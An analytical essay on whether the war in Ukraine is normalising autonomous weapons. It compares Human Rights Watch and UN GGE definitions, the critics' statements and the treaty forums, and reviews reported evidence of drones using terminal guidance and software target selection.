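# The argument that the war in Ukraine is making autonomous weapons normal

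## Autonomous weapons, their critics and the two UN forums

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets based on what its sensors detect. Militaries have had some of these weapons for years, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2014, states have discussed at the United Nations whether the newer ones need their own treaty. Advocates of a treaty, including the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, the UN Secretary-General and the Future of Life Institute, now cite the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argue that the war is a sign that such weapons are arriving and that new law is needed quickly. Whether they are right depends in large part on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and people in the debate do not all use the same definition.

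### Two definitions

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes autonomous weapons systems as weapons that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs", where "engage" is the military term for attack. After a person activates the system, software analyses data from cameras, radar or heat sensors until it finds a target, and the weapon fires without anyone approving or reviewing the shot. The definition is deliberately wide and does not depend on whether the system uses artificial intelligence or whether anybody dies. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to cover every system that fits the definition but ban only some.

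The rival wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva, which discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft of elements for a possible agreement, characterises a LAWS as an integrated set of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening as it does so. A system still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets (subparagraph A) or if someone can use it without killing, for example to destroy equipment (subparagraph B). Subparagraph C leaves room to change the wording later and to exclude some types of system.

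This definition differs from the campaigners' version in two words, "identify" and "lethal". In January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked states to delete "lethal" and warned that "identify" could narrow the range of weapons covered. The definition joins three verbs with "and", so it covers only systems that do all three things alone. A manufacturer or an army could therefore add a token human step to one of them, such as a click to confirm that an object on the screen is a vehicle, and declare the weapon outside the definition. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, shares this concern in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The GGE dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would drop it again and treat identification as part of selection.

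### One drone, three settings

A small drone might carry an explosive charge, a camera and an onboard computer that can recognise vehicles. Its crew could use it in three ways.

In *piloted flight*, a pilot watches the camera feed and steers the drone into a truck. A human does all the selecting and engaging, so this attack falls outside both definitions.

In a *marked attack*, the pilot draws a box around a truck on the screen, and then jamming cuts the radio link. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen, tracks the truck and completes the attack. This too falls outside Human Rights Watch's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target and the software only engaged it. The December rolling text probably excludes it as well, but less clearly. Subparagraph A includes systems whose operator has set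 "the parameters of the target(s)", and the text does not specify whether marking one particular truck counts as setting parameters.

States argued over this gap at the GGE's last session, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). By then subparagraph A had a second sentence, which excludes attacks on a target, or a "specific group of targets", that humans have determined. Ireland called the sentence a loophole because the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer the system runs and the further it travels. Neither definition sets a time limit, although the drone example shows that time matters. Four seconds after the link drops, the truck is still where the pilot saw it. Five minutes later, it may have stopped beside a clinic, or the tracker may have lost it behind some trees and locked on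 to a similar truck, in which case the software has in effect selected a target.

Another difficulty is how to treat a group of targets. Suppose the pilot marks a column of six trucks and the drone chooses which to hit. Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to pick every member of the group. The GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept "specific" before "group". He explained in a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026 that a particular formation the attackers have identified is a specific group. The attack on the column therefore stays outside the GGE's characterisation. Whether it falls under Human Rights Watch's wording is arguable, since software picked the truck that was hit.

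In an *area search*, the crew sends the drone to a patch of ground to find and strike whatever matches its target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the system treats as a target, such as a shape, a heat signature or a sound. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 proposed in *Target profiles* (2020) to base the definition of the whole subject on this idea. Both definitions apply here, because the machine chooses the individual target from a category that people have chosen. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives on a match. Its users have decided in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, but they have made no decision about the particular radar it strikes. Sari says of a different weapon that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether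 the thing in view is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

It is unclear whether "autonomous" should describe a drone or a particular flight. A US statement to the GGE under *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) applied the term to the flight. It described a missile that is semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a chosen tank and autonomous when the operator sends it to loiter and find tanks for itself, with no technical difference between the two. The Chair's reading in September 2026 instead classified a system by what it "is capable of". Taken literally, that would make a drone with a search mode a LAWS even while a pilot flies it by hand, although the sentence about human-determined targets is closer to the US view. Two lists of autonomous weapons can therefore differ on whether they include the same model of drone without either being wrong.

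The common terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are only partly helpful. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) explains that a human in the loop must approve the use of lethal force, one on the loop can watch and step in, and one out of the loop can do neither. In piloted flight, the human is in the loop. In an area search, the human is out of the loop, or on it if the radio still works. In a marked attack, the human starts in the loop and ends out of it.

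Unlike autonomous weapons, decision-support systems propose or rank targets for a human, who then decides whether to attack. A program that scans drone video and flags twelve vehicles for an officer to consider does not itself attack, and it can be used with any of the three settings, including piloted flight. Public debate often confuses the two kinds of system. Creutz notes that international reports tend to mention Israel's Lavender, an AI-assisted system for identifying suspected Hamas members, alongside the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. If a person decides on each strike, Lavender is a decision-support system. That person may still check the targets carelessly, and the rolling text asks states to guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. But approving a recommendation without scrutiny is a different problem from having no human decision, and a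 treaty written around the definitions above would not cover it.

### Meaningful human control

The campaigners want *meaningful human control*, which means that a person understands the weapon, can foresee its effects and decides on the use of force. *A Hazard to Human Rights* divides this into components that regulations could address. Operators must understand how the system works. The technology must be predictable and reliable, and must let the operator intervene. Its use must be limited by area, time and type of target.

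In a statement to the GGE in May 2025, Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute control is unnecessary but insisted that people exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before it. It added that the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. By that standard, an attack on a target the operator has marked looks acceptable if the link fails only seconds before impact, but letting a weapon search an area for targets looks doubtful unless the area is small and the search is short.

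The GGE uses a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and lists measures to secure it, including limits on duration, area and the number of attacks a system may make by itself. Human Rights Watch has little objection to the new wording, but it criticizes the text for treating control as something states should ensure without banning weapons that inherently lack it.

Sari thinks the standard tells commanders too little. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the particular target is a military one. If a machine picks the target after launch, nobody can complete that check beforehand. A rule that reserved every legal assessment for humans would therefore ban all autonomous weapons, yet most of those who ask for such a rule, including the Red Cross, propose to ban only some. Sari would let the machine do the checking, provided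 that the operator can predict how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. He concedes that current systems cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and that a weapon might have to break off its attack whenever that judgement is needed. He and Human Rights Watch are therefore fairly close in practice when the target is a tank in an empty field. Human Rights Watch's insistence on a person at the time of the attack is most persuasive when the target is a truck beside a clinic, because a machine might be able to verify the target but could not weigh the harm to civilians.

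### The four critics

**Stop Killer Robots** is a coalition of some 270 civil society organisations. Creutz dates its launch to 2012, while the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives 2013. The coalition wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used to target people. It supports the ban on practical grounds, because the risk of unlawful killings is high, and on moral grounds, telling the GGE that no machine is "capable of recognizing a human as a human being". The Red Cross seeks a similar ban, but the ICRC (2026) words it as covering systems that target humans "directly", which would seem to leave out drones that target crewed tanks.

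**Human Rights Watch**, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses in war and peace, co-founded the coalition and does much of its legal drafting in public. Its proposed treaty would require meaningful human control over the use of force, ban systems that by their nature lack such control or that target people, and regulate all other systems. It also wants the treaty to bind police forces. It and the Harvard clinic have argued since 2014 that these weapons threaten human rights in peacetime as well as in war.

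**The UN Secretary-General**, António Guterres, can report and urge action but has no vote. In his *New Agenda for Peace* of 2023, he urged states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. As UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises the proposal, it would prohibit LAWS that operate without human control or oversight and that cannot be used lawfully in war, and would regulate all other types. If a weapon must meet both conditions to be prohibited, this ban is narrower than the one campaigners want. It also contains no separate prohibition on targeting people.

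**The Future of Life Institute** is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It entered the debate in the mid-2010s with an open letter from AI and robotics researchers that has gathered more than 34,000 signatures. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for a ban on weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or escape meaningful human control, and for regulation of the rest. The Institute's definition is the narrowest of the four in one respect, because it covers only weapons that use AI to identify, select and kill *human* targets. Human Rights Watch's definition includes a drone that searches for unmanned radar stations and the Institute's does not, so the two may not mean the same thing when they report that autonomous weapons are in use.

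### How the two forums decide

The GGE belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its detailed rules are in attached protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. One protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had made them a normal weapon, so advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons long hoped for a sixth protocol that would cover them.

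To get a protocol, the parties would have to agree on a mandate to negotiate, then on a text, and governments would then have to join. The parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) complains that this lets a single country reject what all the others accept. Russia did so in November 2026, when it blocked formal negotiations and left the parties with more talks until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Without a protocol, the CCW can still produce principles and agreed language, such as the GGE's elements, which carry some political weight but create no new legal duties.

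The General Assembly in New York includes all 193 UN members, each with one vote and none with a veto. Resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. They are not binding, but they can request a report from the Secretary-General or call a meeting. The resolution that passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 led to two days of discussion the following May. The Assembly can also consider policing and human rights, which the CCW mostly leaves aside because it was built around armed conflict.

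The UN General Assembly can convene a conference to write a treaty, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Human Rights Watch accepts the risk that major states would stay out again, and asks for a forum with voting and deadlines. Russia calls discussion outside the CCW counterproductive, and Britain, in milder terms, also prefers to keep the talks in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. That preference clearly suits a government that wants no treaty, but there is also a real argument for it. A majority in New York could adopt rules over the objections of the states that build most of these weapons, and those states could then decline to sign.

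## The argument that Ukraine is making autonomous targeting normal

The four critics mostly make their case about Ukraine in short speeches, press releases and briefings for diplomats. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use there or still to come. Hardly anyone says explicitly that the war is making such weapons normal.

### What each critic has said

Stop Killer Robots has made stronger claims about autonomous weapons in Ukraine over two years. In September 2024 its spokesperson Peter Asaro said that most drones were not autonomous weapons, but that some in Ukraine were starting to have "some type of autonomous targeting capability", according to AOL's *Threat of 'killer robots' in Ukraine increasingly realistic, warns expert*. The coalition's speech to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee a month later, *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly,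 First Committee*, dealt with Gaza and did not mention Ukraine. On 12 May 2025, in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems*, the coalition told diplomats that autonomous weapons were no longer a future problem, and pointed to the "reported use" of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in both Gaza and Ukraine. By August 2026 it had dropped the word "reported". It wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that autonomous weapons are "now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine", and linked to a *New York Times Magazine* article as support.

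These are different claims. A drone that follows a marked truck after its radio link fails may well have a concerning level of autonomy, but it is not an autonomous weapon by Asaro's own definition.

António Guterres has been vaguer, telling the Security Council in December 2024 that recent conflicts had become "testing grounds" for military AI, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms* (2024). He used the phrase again on 24 September 2025, about "AI-powered targeting and autonomy", but named no war, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council on "Artificial intelligence and international peace and security"*. In the same debate, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, applied the phrase to Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. The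 trade outlet Robotics and Automation News then made its own link between Guterres's sentence and Ukraine.

Guterres did not name a war in his Geneva speech of July 2026 either. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called lethal autonomous weapons "killer robots", asked for a ban and urged states not to "wait for atrocity to act". A UN video team summarised the speech in *Geneva / Global Dialogue on AI Governance Opening* (2026) and wrote that killer robots are "already the norm" on the battlefield, which is a plain claim of normalisation but not one that Guterres made.

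In August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the Red Cross committee, issued a joint appeal that again named no war. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reported for the Associated Press that neither organisation had confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Stop Killer Robots told states the same month that deployment had begun. The appeal and the campaign could both be right if the weapons in use target vehicles or radars rather than people. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) made this distinction, reporting that no use against human targets is known.

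Human Rights Watch has changed its account too. In April 2025 it wrote in *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* (2025) that weapons "incorporating autonomy are being developed" in Ukraine, which it listed with Libya, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Gaza. It added that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks. Fourteen months later, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it named two drones from the war, Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet, as examples of autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. Its source for the Saker Scout is a *Forbes* article from October 2023, so that evidence was already public when it made the 2025 statement about human decisions. Its September 2026 statement to the GGE, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), based the case for negotiations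 on twelve years of diplomatic work and did not mention any war.

Three months before the full-scale invasion, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *An introduction to the issue of autonomous weapons* (2021) that weapons able to select and kill people on their own "are already here". It cited a UN report on Libya and warned that an "accelerating rate" of use meant time was running out. According to *Nations debate future of AI weapons at UN*, a rewritten Reuters story, the Institute has identified about 200 autonomous weapons systems in use in places such as Africa, the Middle East and Ukraine. That figure doesn't show how many attacks involved software choosing the target.

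The clearest statement of the normalisation claim comes from outside the four. Peter Burt (2023) made it in *It's time to stop the drift towards 'Killer Robots'*, a *Peace News* article about the work of Drone Wars UK, a British group that studies armed drones. He argued that both sides in Ukraine are deploying weapons with some autonomy, and that this creates "pressure towards normalising the development of autonomous military systems". He also cautioned that there was no evidence yet that the Russian KYB-BLA, a drone that can loiter over an area before it attacks, had flown in autonomous mode in Ukraine, and he thought manufacturers' claims about it were almost certainly exaggerated. His argument therefore does not require proof that machines have chosen their own targets, only a new generation of weapons in which a human approves the attack and a technical upgrade could remove that step.

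### The weight of Gaza

Several of these critics give Gaza at least as much weight as Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots has paired the two since 2025, and in February 2026 it again cited both as proof of the dangers of military AI (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, begins its account of current use with Israeli target lists and then turns to Ukraine. The difference in emphasis is largest at Human Rights Watch, which has investigated four Israeli digital tools itself but relies on others' reporting and analysis for AI in Ukraine. Common Dreams (2026) reports that after Guterres's speech in July 2026, social media users complained that he was still talking "in IFs" while Israel was using AI in Gaza.

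However, the tools in Gaza are decision-support systems. In its speech to the *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (October 2025), Stop Killer Robots listed Gaza, Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen as places where armies use AI decision support, and warned of a "slide" towards machines making the decisions. The coalition has also widened its remit to include AI targeting and decision support, as its director explains in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. It and Human Rights Watch now want a moratorium on any use of AI as the basis for targeting decisions. That demand fits the evidence from Gaza better than a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not cover these tools.

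People make a similar mistake with ordinary drones. UN News (2025) opened a story about autonomous weapons with Russia's drone attacks on civilians in Kherson. Those attacks are horrifying because pilots pick out the victims on a video feed. They are evidence about Russian conduct but provide very little evidence about autonomy.

### Four premises

Put together, the statements amount to an argument with four premises:

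1. Autonomous targeting is in use in Ukraine.
2. The war is bringing it sooner than it would otherwise have come.
3. When armies use such weapons without rules, the practice comes to count as acceptable and spreads.
4. A treaty can still prevent this, but not for long.

The second premise is about acceleration and the third is about normalisation, though campaigners often treat them as one claim. Asaro gave the best account of acceleration in his 2024 interview. He said that a country whose independence is at stake will try anything that might help, and will push boundaries further than it would in peacetime. Testing this claim about timing is difficult because it requires estimating when the same weapons would have arrived without the war. The Future of Life Institute was already describing an accelerating rate in 2021, which suggests that the trend was under way before the war.

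Normalisation concerns what people come to accept, and it can happen slowly. Navies adopted automatic anti-missile guns over decades, mostly in peacetime, and few people now object to them. A weapon can also spread quickly without becoming accepted. The First World War brought poison gas into mass use within months, and governments responded in 1925 with a protocol against using it. So even if the war in Ukraine has sped up the development of autonomous drones by ten years, the world will not necessarily accept them. If the war has had no effect on the pace of development, armies might still get used to the result. The remedies also differ, since acceleration is a reason for diplomats to work faster, while normalisation is a reason for governments to object now, in public, to particular uses, whether or not a treaty is near.

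### How a practice becomes a norm

The third premise is based on the work of Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations. They argue that norms also grow out of what people do when they design, test and operate weapons, often with no debate. Researchers in their field usually describe norms as a product of public argument, in which campaigners and governments debate a rule, write it down and then press others to follow it. Bode and Huelss set out their theory in a 2018 article, *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, and developed it in a 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*.

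They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of norm. Fundamental norms are broad principles, such as the principle that armies must spare civilians. Procedural norms are working standards, such as how long an operator looks at a screen before approving a strike. Engineers and officers settle these standards among themselves, under time pressure and with the equipment they have. If enough of them settle on very little human involvement, that becomes normal practice, and the broad principle loses much of its content even though no government has disputed it.

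Air defence is their main historical case, and Burt gives the same account of it. As designers handed more tasks to computers, human operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. They remained formally in charge but had only seconds to judge a complex system's output, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries twice attacked friendly aircraft. Lavender, the Israeli system used in Gaza, may be a newer example. According to the press investigation that Human Rights Watch cites, intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, and in many cases checked only that the target was male. Presumably no legislature decided that 20 seconds was enough. Human Rights Watch warns of a similar process, in which civilian protection "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgement, though it was writing about decision support. Gaza is therefore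 good evidence for the third premise, though not for the first.

There are also signs of how these practices could spread. Human Rights Watch cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Ukraine had opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models, and objects that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. Stop Killer Robots says that battlefield technologies often move on to policing and border control. At the launch of the joint appeal, Mélanie Régimbal, head of the UN disarmament office's Geneva branch, said that autonomous functions were becoming cheaper and easier to build into existing weapons, according to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*.

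All this makes the third premise plausible, but only as a claim about what can happen. The theory explains how practices can become normal, but not how to predict which ones will. States may have accepted automatic air defence because it mostly shoots at missiles and protects a ship's crew, and those reasons don't apply to weapons that hunt infantry. Heavy use can also produce disgust, as it did with gas. Autonomous weapons already face a lot of opposition, and Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Bode and Huelss's theory would imply that speeches in New York matter less than what goes into training manuals and purchase orders, and this seems right. The best evidence for normalisation would be an army outside the war that rewrote its doctrine to require less human involvement and gave Ukraine as the reason. The four critics' statements quoted above include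 no such example.

### How long a treaty remains possible

For five years, people have warned that the chance to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons is about to disappear. The Future of Life Institute said so in 2021 and Burt in 2023. In April 2024 Anna Hehir, who leads the Institute's work on autonomous weapons, spoke of a unique window for a treaty, according to Axios' *Anna Hehir* (2024). Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that states "still have time to act". Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline, and states missed it when Russia used its veto in November. These warnings are hard to test unless someone says what would count as too late.

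Régimbal wants limits before harmful practices "become entrenched and difficult to reverse", while Asaro hopes for a ban before armies become "overly reliant" on autonomous weapons. Asaro's threshold is more useful because one can ask whether a given army could still fight without them.

The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the first. If autonomous weapons are in everyday use in Ukraine, it is too late to prevent them, and if they are not, the first premise is overstated. The joint appeal avoids this problem by objecting specifically to machines that target people, which, in its view, nobody has clearly used yet. Stop Killer Robots can give the same answer, since it wants a complete ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but its statement that deployment has begun does not specify whether people are the targets.

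Widespread use of a weapon does not make a ban impossible, as landmines and cluster munitions show. Armies had laid tens of millions of anti-personnel mines before most governments agreed to ban them in 1997, and cluster munitions had been standard equipment for decades before a treaty banned them in 2008. The ban on chemical weapons, Asaro's favourite precedent, also came after a war in which armies had used them on a huge scale. Campaigners against autonomous weapons know this history. Mines Action Canada managed Stop Killer Robots' money and staff until the coalition set up its own Geneva secretariat in 2025, and Human Rights Watch took the cluster munitions treaty as a model in 2022, according to Shingetsu News Agency's *Killer Robots Take Flight in Ukraine War* (2022).

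One reply is that people die while a ban is delayed, as they did with mines. That is a good reason to hurry, but it does not show that a later ban would be impossible. A better reply is that states can ban a weapon after it has become normal, but the ban holds best among those that need the weapon least. Most of the governments that gave up mines could defend themselves without them. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning them. When the threat from Russia grew, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty, and Ukraine declared its obligations suspended. Autonomy may be even harder to give up than mines, which a government can count and destroy, because it is partly software. An army that deletes a drone's search mode can load it again overnight.

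The premise is therefore easier to defend in a weaker form, which is that with each year of reliance on autonomous targeting, states would probably give up more by signing a treaty and fewer would be willing to sign. The history of earlier weapons gives no evidence of a particular year after which a treaty becomes impossible.

Some commentators accept that the weapons are in use but draw a different conclusion. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, published in Transformer, states that autonomous weapons cause casualties in Ukraine every day and asks states to get past a "ban or bust" mentality. This conflicts with the four critics' position less than it seems to, because all four already propose to ban some systems and regulate the others.

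### Ukraine's right to defend itself

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister and technology chief, called fully autonomous drones a "logical and inevitable next step". He later told the *Guardian* that "we strive for full autonomy", as quoted in *Militaries are going autonomous. But will AI lead to new wars?*. Ukraine has a serious argument for this. It did not start the war, its infantry is increasingly outnumbered, and Keaten reports that Kyiv wants armed robots to take some of the pressure off. It seems perverse to ask the victim of an invasion to give up a weapon that might save its soldiers, particularly when the invader is blocking the treaty.

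Asaro answered the point about inevitability in May 2025, in *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, on behalf of ICRAC, a committee of scholars that helped to found Stop Killer Robots. He denied that autonomous weapons were technically inevitable or practically necessary and said they would probably cause more civilian harm. A second answer is that the law of war binds both sides equally, so Ukraine may not use poison gas, for example, however just its cause. A third is that the proposed bans would restrict Ukraine less than the objection implies, because they would still allow terminal guidance.

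According to *The Frankenstein War*, Ukraine's President Zelensky told the United Nations in September 2025 that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because it now included AI, and he called for regulation. It is consistent to build a weapon while asking for limits on it if the limits also apply to the enemy, but that condition is hard to meet. A ban on drones that hunt soldiers by themselves would deprive Ukraine of a useful weapon, and it would not bind Russia if Russia stayed out. The critics have no good answer to this beyond the hope that stigma would eventually influence Moscow.

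The objection also partly supports the third premise. A minister who describes full autonomy as logical and inevitable is presenting it as acceptable, and many of the governments that would normally protest are Ukraine's allies. They would find it much easier to condemn the same weapon if only Russia had it.

### Machines and frightened soldiers

The last objection is that normalisation may not be bad, even if the first three premises are true. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot could behave better than a soldier because it feels no fear or anger and, with no need to protect itself, can hold its fire until it is sure. Semafor's report on the reaction to Guterres's July speech presented this view alongside that of a philosopher who thinks robots would spare young people the "moral burden" of killing. Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the American arms company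 Anduril, says the choice is between smart weapons and dumb ones.

Human Rights Watch gives a practical reply and a moral one. In its *Statement on Humanitarian Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), it expressed serious doubts that machines could tell lawful from unlawful targets, and it often gives the example of a wounded soldier trying to surrender. In *A Hazard to Human Rights*, it admits that soldiers and police officers commit terrible abuses, but argues that people, unlike machines, can respect the rights of others and can understand and face the consequences when they fail to.

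The practical reply is strong against a cheap drone with a small camera, but it would weaken if testing showed that some system made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Luckey's argument also depends on accuracy, which somebody would first have to demonstrate in combat conditions. *Common Dreams* answers Luckey with the civilian deaths from AI-assisted strikes in Gaza, but people approved those strikes, so the deaths show what can happen when people carelessly use a quickly generated list of targets. The moral reply does not depend on error rates. Someone who accepts it will oppose a machine that hunts people even if it never hits the wrong person. If the machine was accurate enough, though, people who reject the moral reply could welcome the normalisation that the critics fear.

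## What is known of autonomous targeting in the war

There is good evidence that both armies in Ukraine use software to steer drones onto their targets. The evidence that software has also chosen the targets is weaker, although it became much stronger in 2026. Almost all of it comes from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone makers, who know more than anyone else willing to talk. But some of them sell drones, and all of them have an interest in Ukraine winning the war.

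### Terminal guidance

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, described terminal guidance in detail in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a policy research institute in Washington. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She put the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones that can navigate by themselves, including on the final approach to the target, so a crew could hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The software needs neither a working radio link nor a skilled pilot in the final seconds, and a new operator can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

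The size of the improvement is uncertain. Kirichenko (2025) gives a rise in the hit rate from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. By those figures, an ordinary drone crew needs two or three attempts per hit, compared with five to ten by Bondar's. The definition of a hit is also loose, since Bondar notes that Ukrainian units expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point of the target.

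In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million that the country built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Bondar cautioned that the real total might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Her estimate of the military's goal doesn't show how many such drones reached the front.

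The distance at which the software can lock on matters for the legal argument. According to the CSIS study, this distance has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, which is long enough for a targeted truck to turn a corner or for someone to walk up to it.

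Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarises the *New York Times Magazine* investigation of 31 December 2025 as an account of drones that need less and less steering and in some cases finish the last seconds of an attack alone. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) also describes drones acting without a human in the final stage. If this investigation is the article that Stop Killer Robots cited as proof that autonomous weapons have been deployed, it is weaker evidence than the coalition needs.

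### Software that finds targets

Recognition software scans the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a target. In October 2026 a Ukrainian user told Radio Svoboda that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it at all (Martyshchenko, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*). If a person then approves the target, the software is providing decision support. But the human decision is worth less when the operator can't make out the object and is approving a computer's guess.

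It is hard to establish how accurately the AI identifies targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty. An anonymous officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. Neither statement shows how often the AI mistakes a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor, for a tank, an error that can kill a civilian rather than just waste a drone.

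Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, coordinates drones in a swarm by letting each one plan its own moves and predict those of the others. A human steps in only to approve strikes. *Ukraine creates AI controlled war drones with limited human judgement* (Hunder, 2024) reported that, as of July 2024, the company had tried this on the battlefield only experimentally. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported that three drones had since chosen when and how to attack, which leaves open who chose the target. If an officer assigned the drones a trench and they divided it up among themselves, they coordinated the attack but did not find the target.

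The word "autonomous" also causes confusion, because the Ukrainian military often uses it to mean merely unmanned. In December 2024 its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines by remote control.

### Strikes in which software chose the target

The best-documented case is a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the *New York Times* investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators said the drone, a Russian model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas for an operator to use. They also carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars,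 on which the investigators found terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the drone should attack.

These clues are not equally strong. The Nvidia computer alone proves little, because a drone that carries one can still be flown by hand. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, that Ukraine recovered in June 2025. It had the same computer and also a radio modem through which Russian operators could fly it from up to 150 kilometres away. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering at the end, but cruise missiles have flown to fixed points without a pilot for decades. Only the code distinguishes a machine that chose its target from one that followed a route, and the account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Officials showed the reporters two other wrecked drones,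 but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article.

People also made more of the decisions than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to that petrol station, where the software looked for propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded. Somebody had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a piloted drone with the same orders might have killed the same people. Of the three settings described earlier, this was an area search, though the area was very small. Human Rights Watch's definition covers it, because software was to pick the tank. Russia could argue that the GGE's draft does not, because humans had determined the target, which was the petrol station.

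It is unclear how common such attacks are. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Kostenko (2026) writes in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that the Ukrainian electronics expert Serhii Beskrestnov, known as Flash, was already describing mass use there three days before the deaths.

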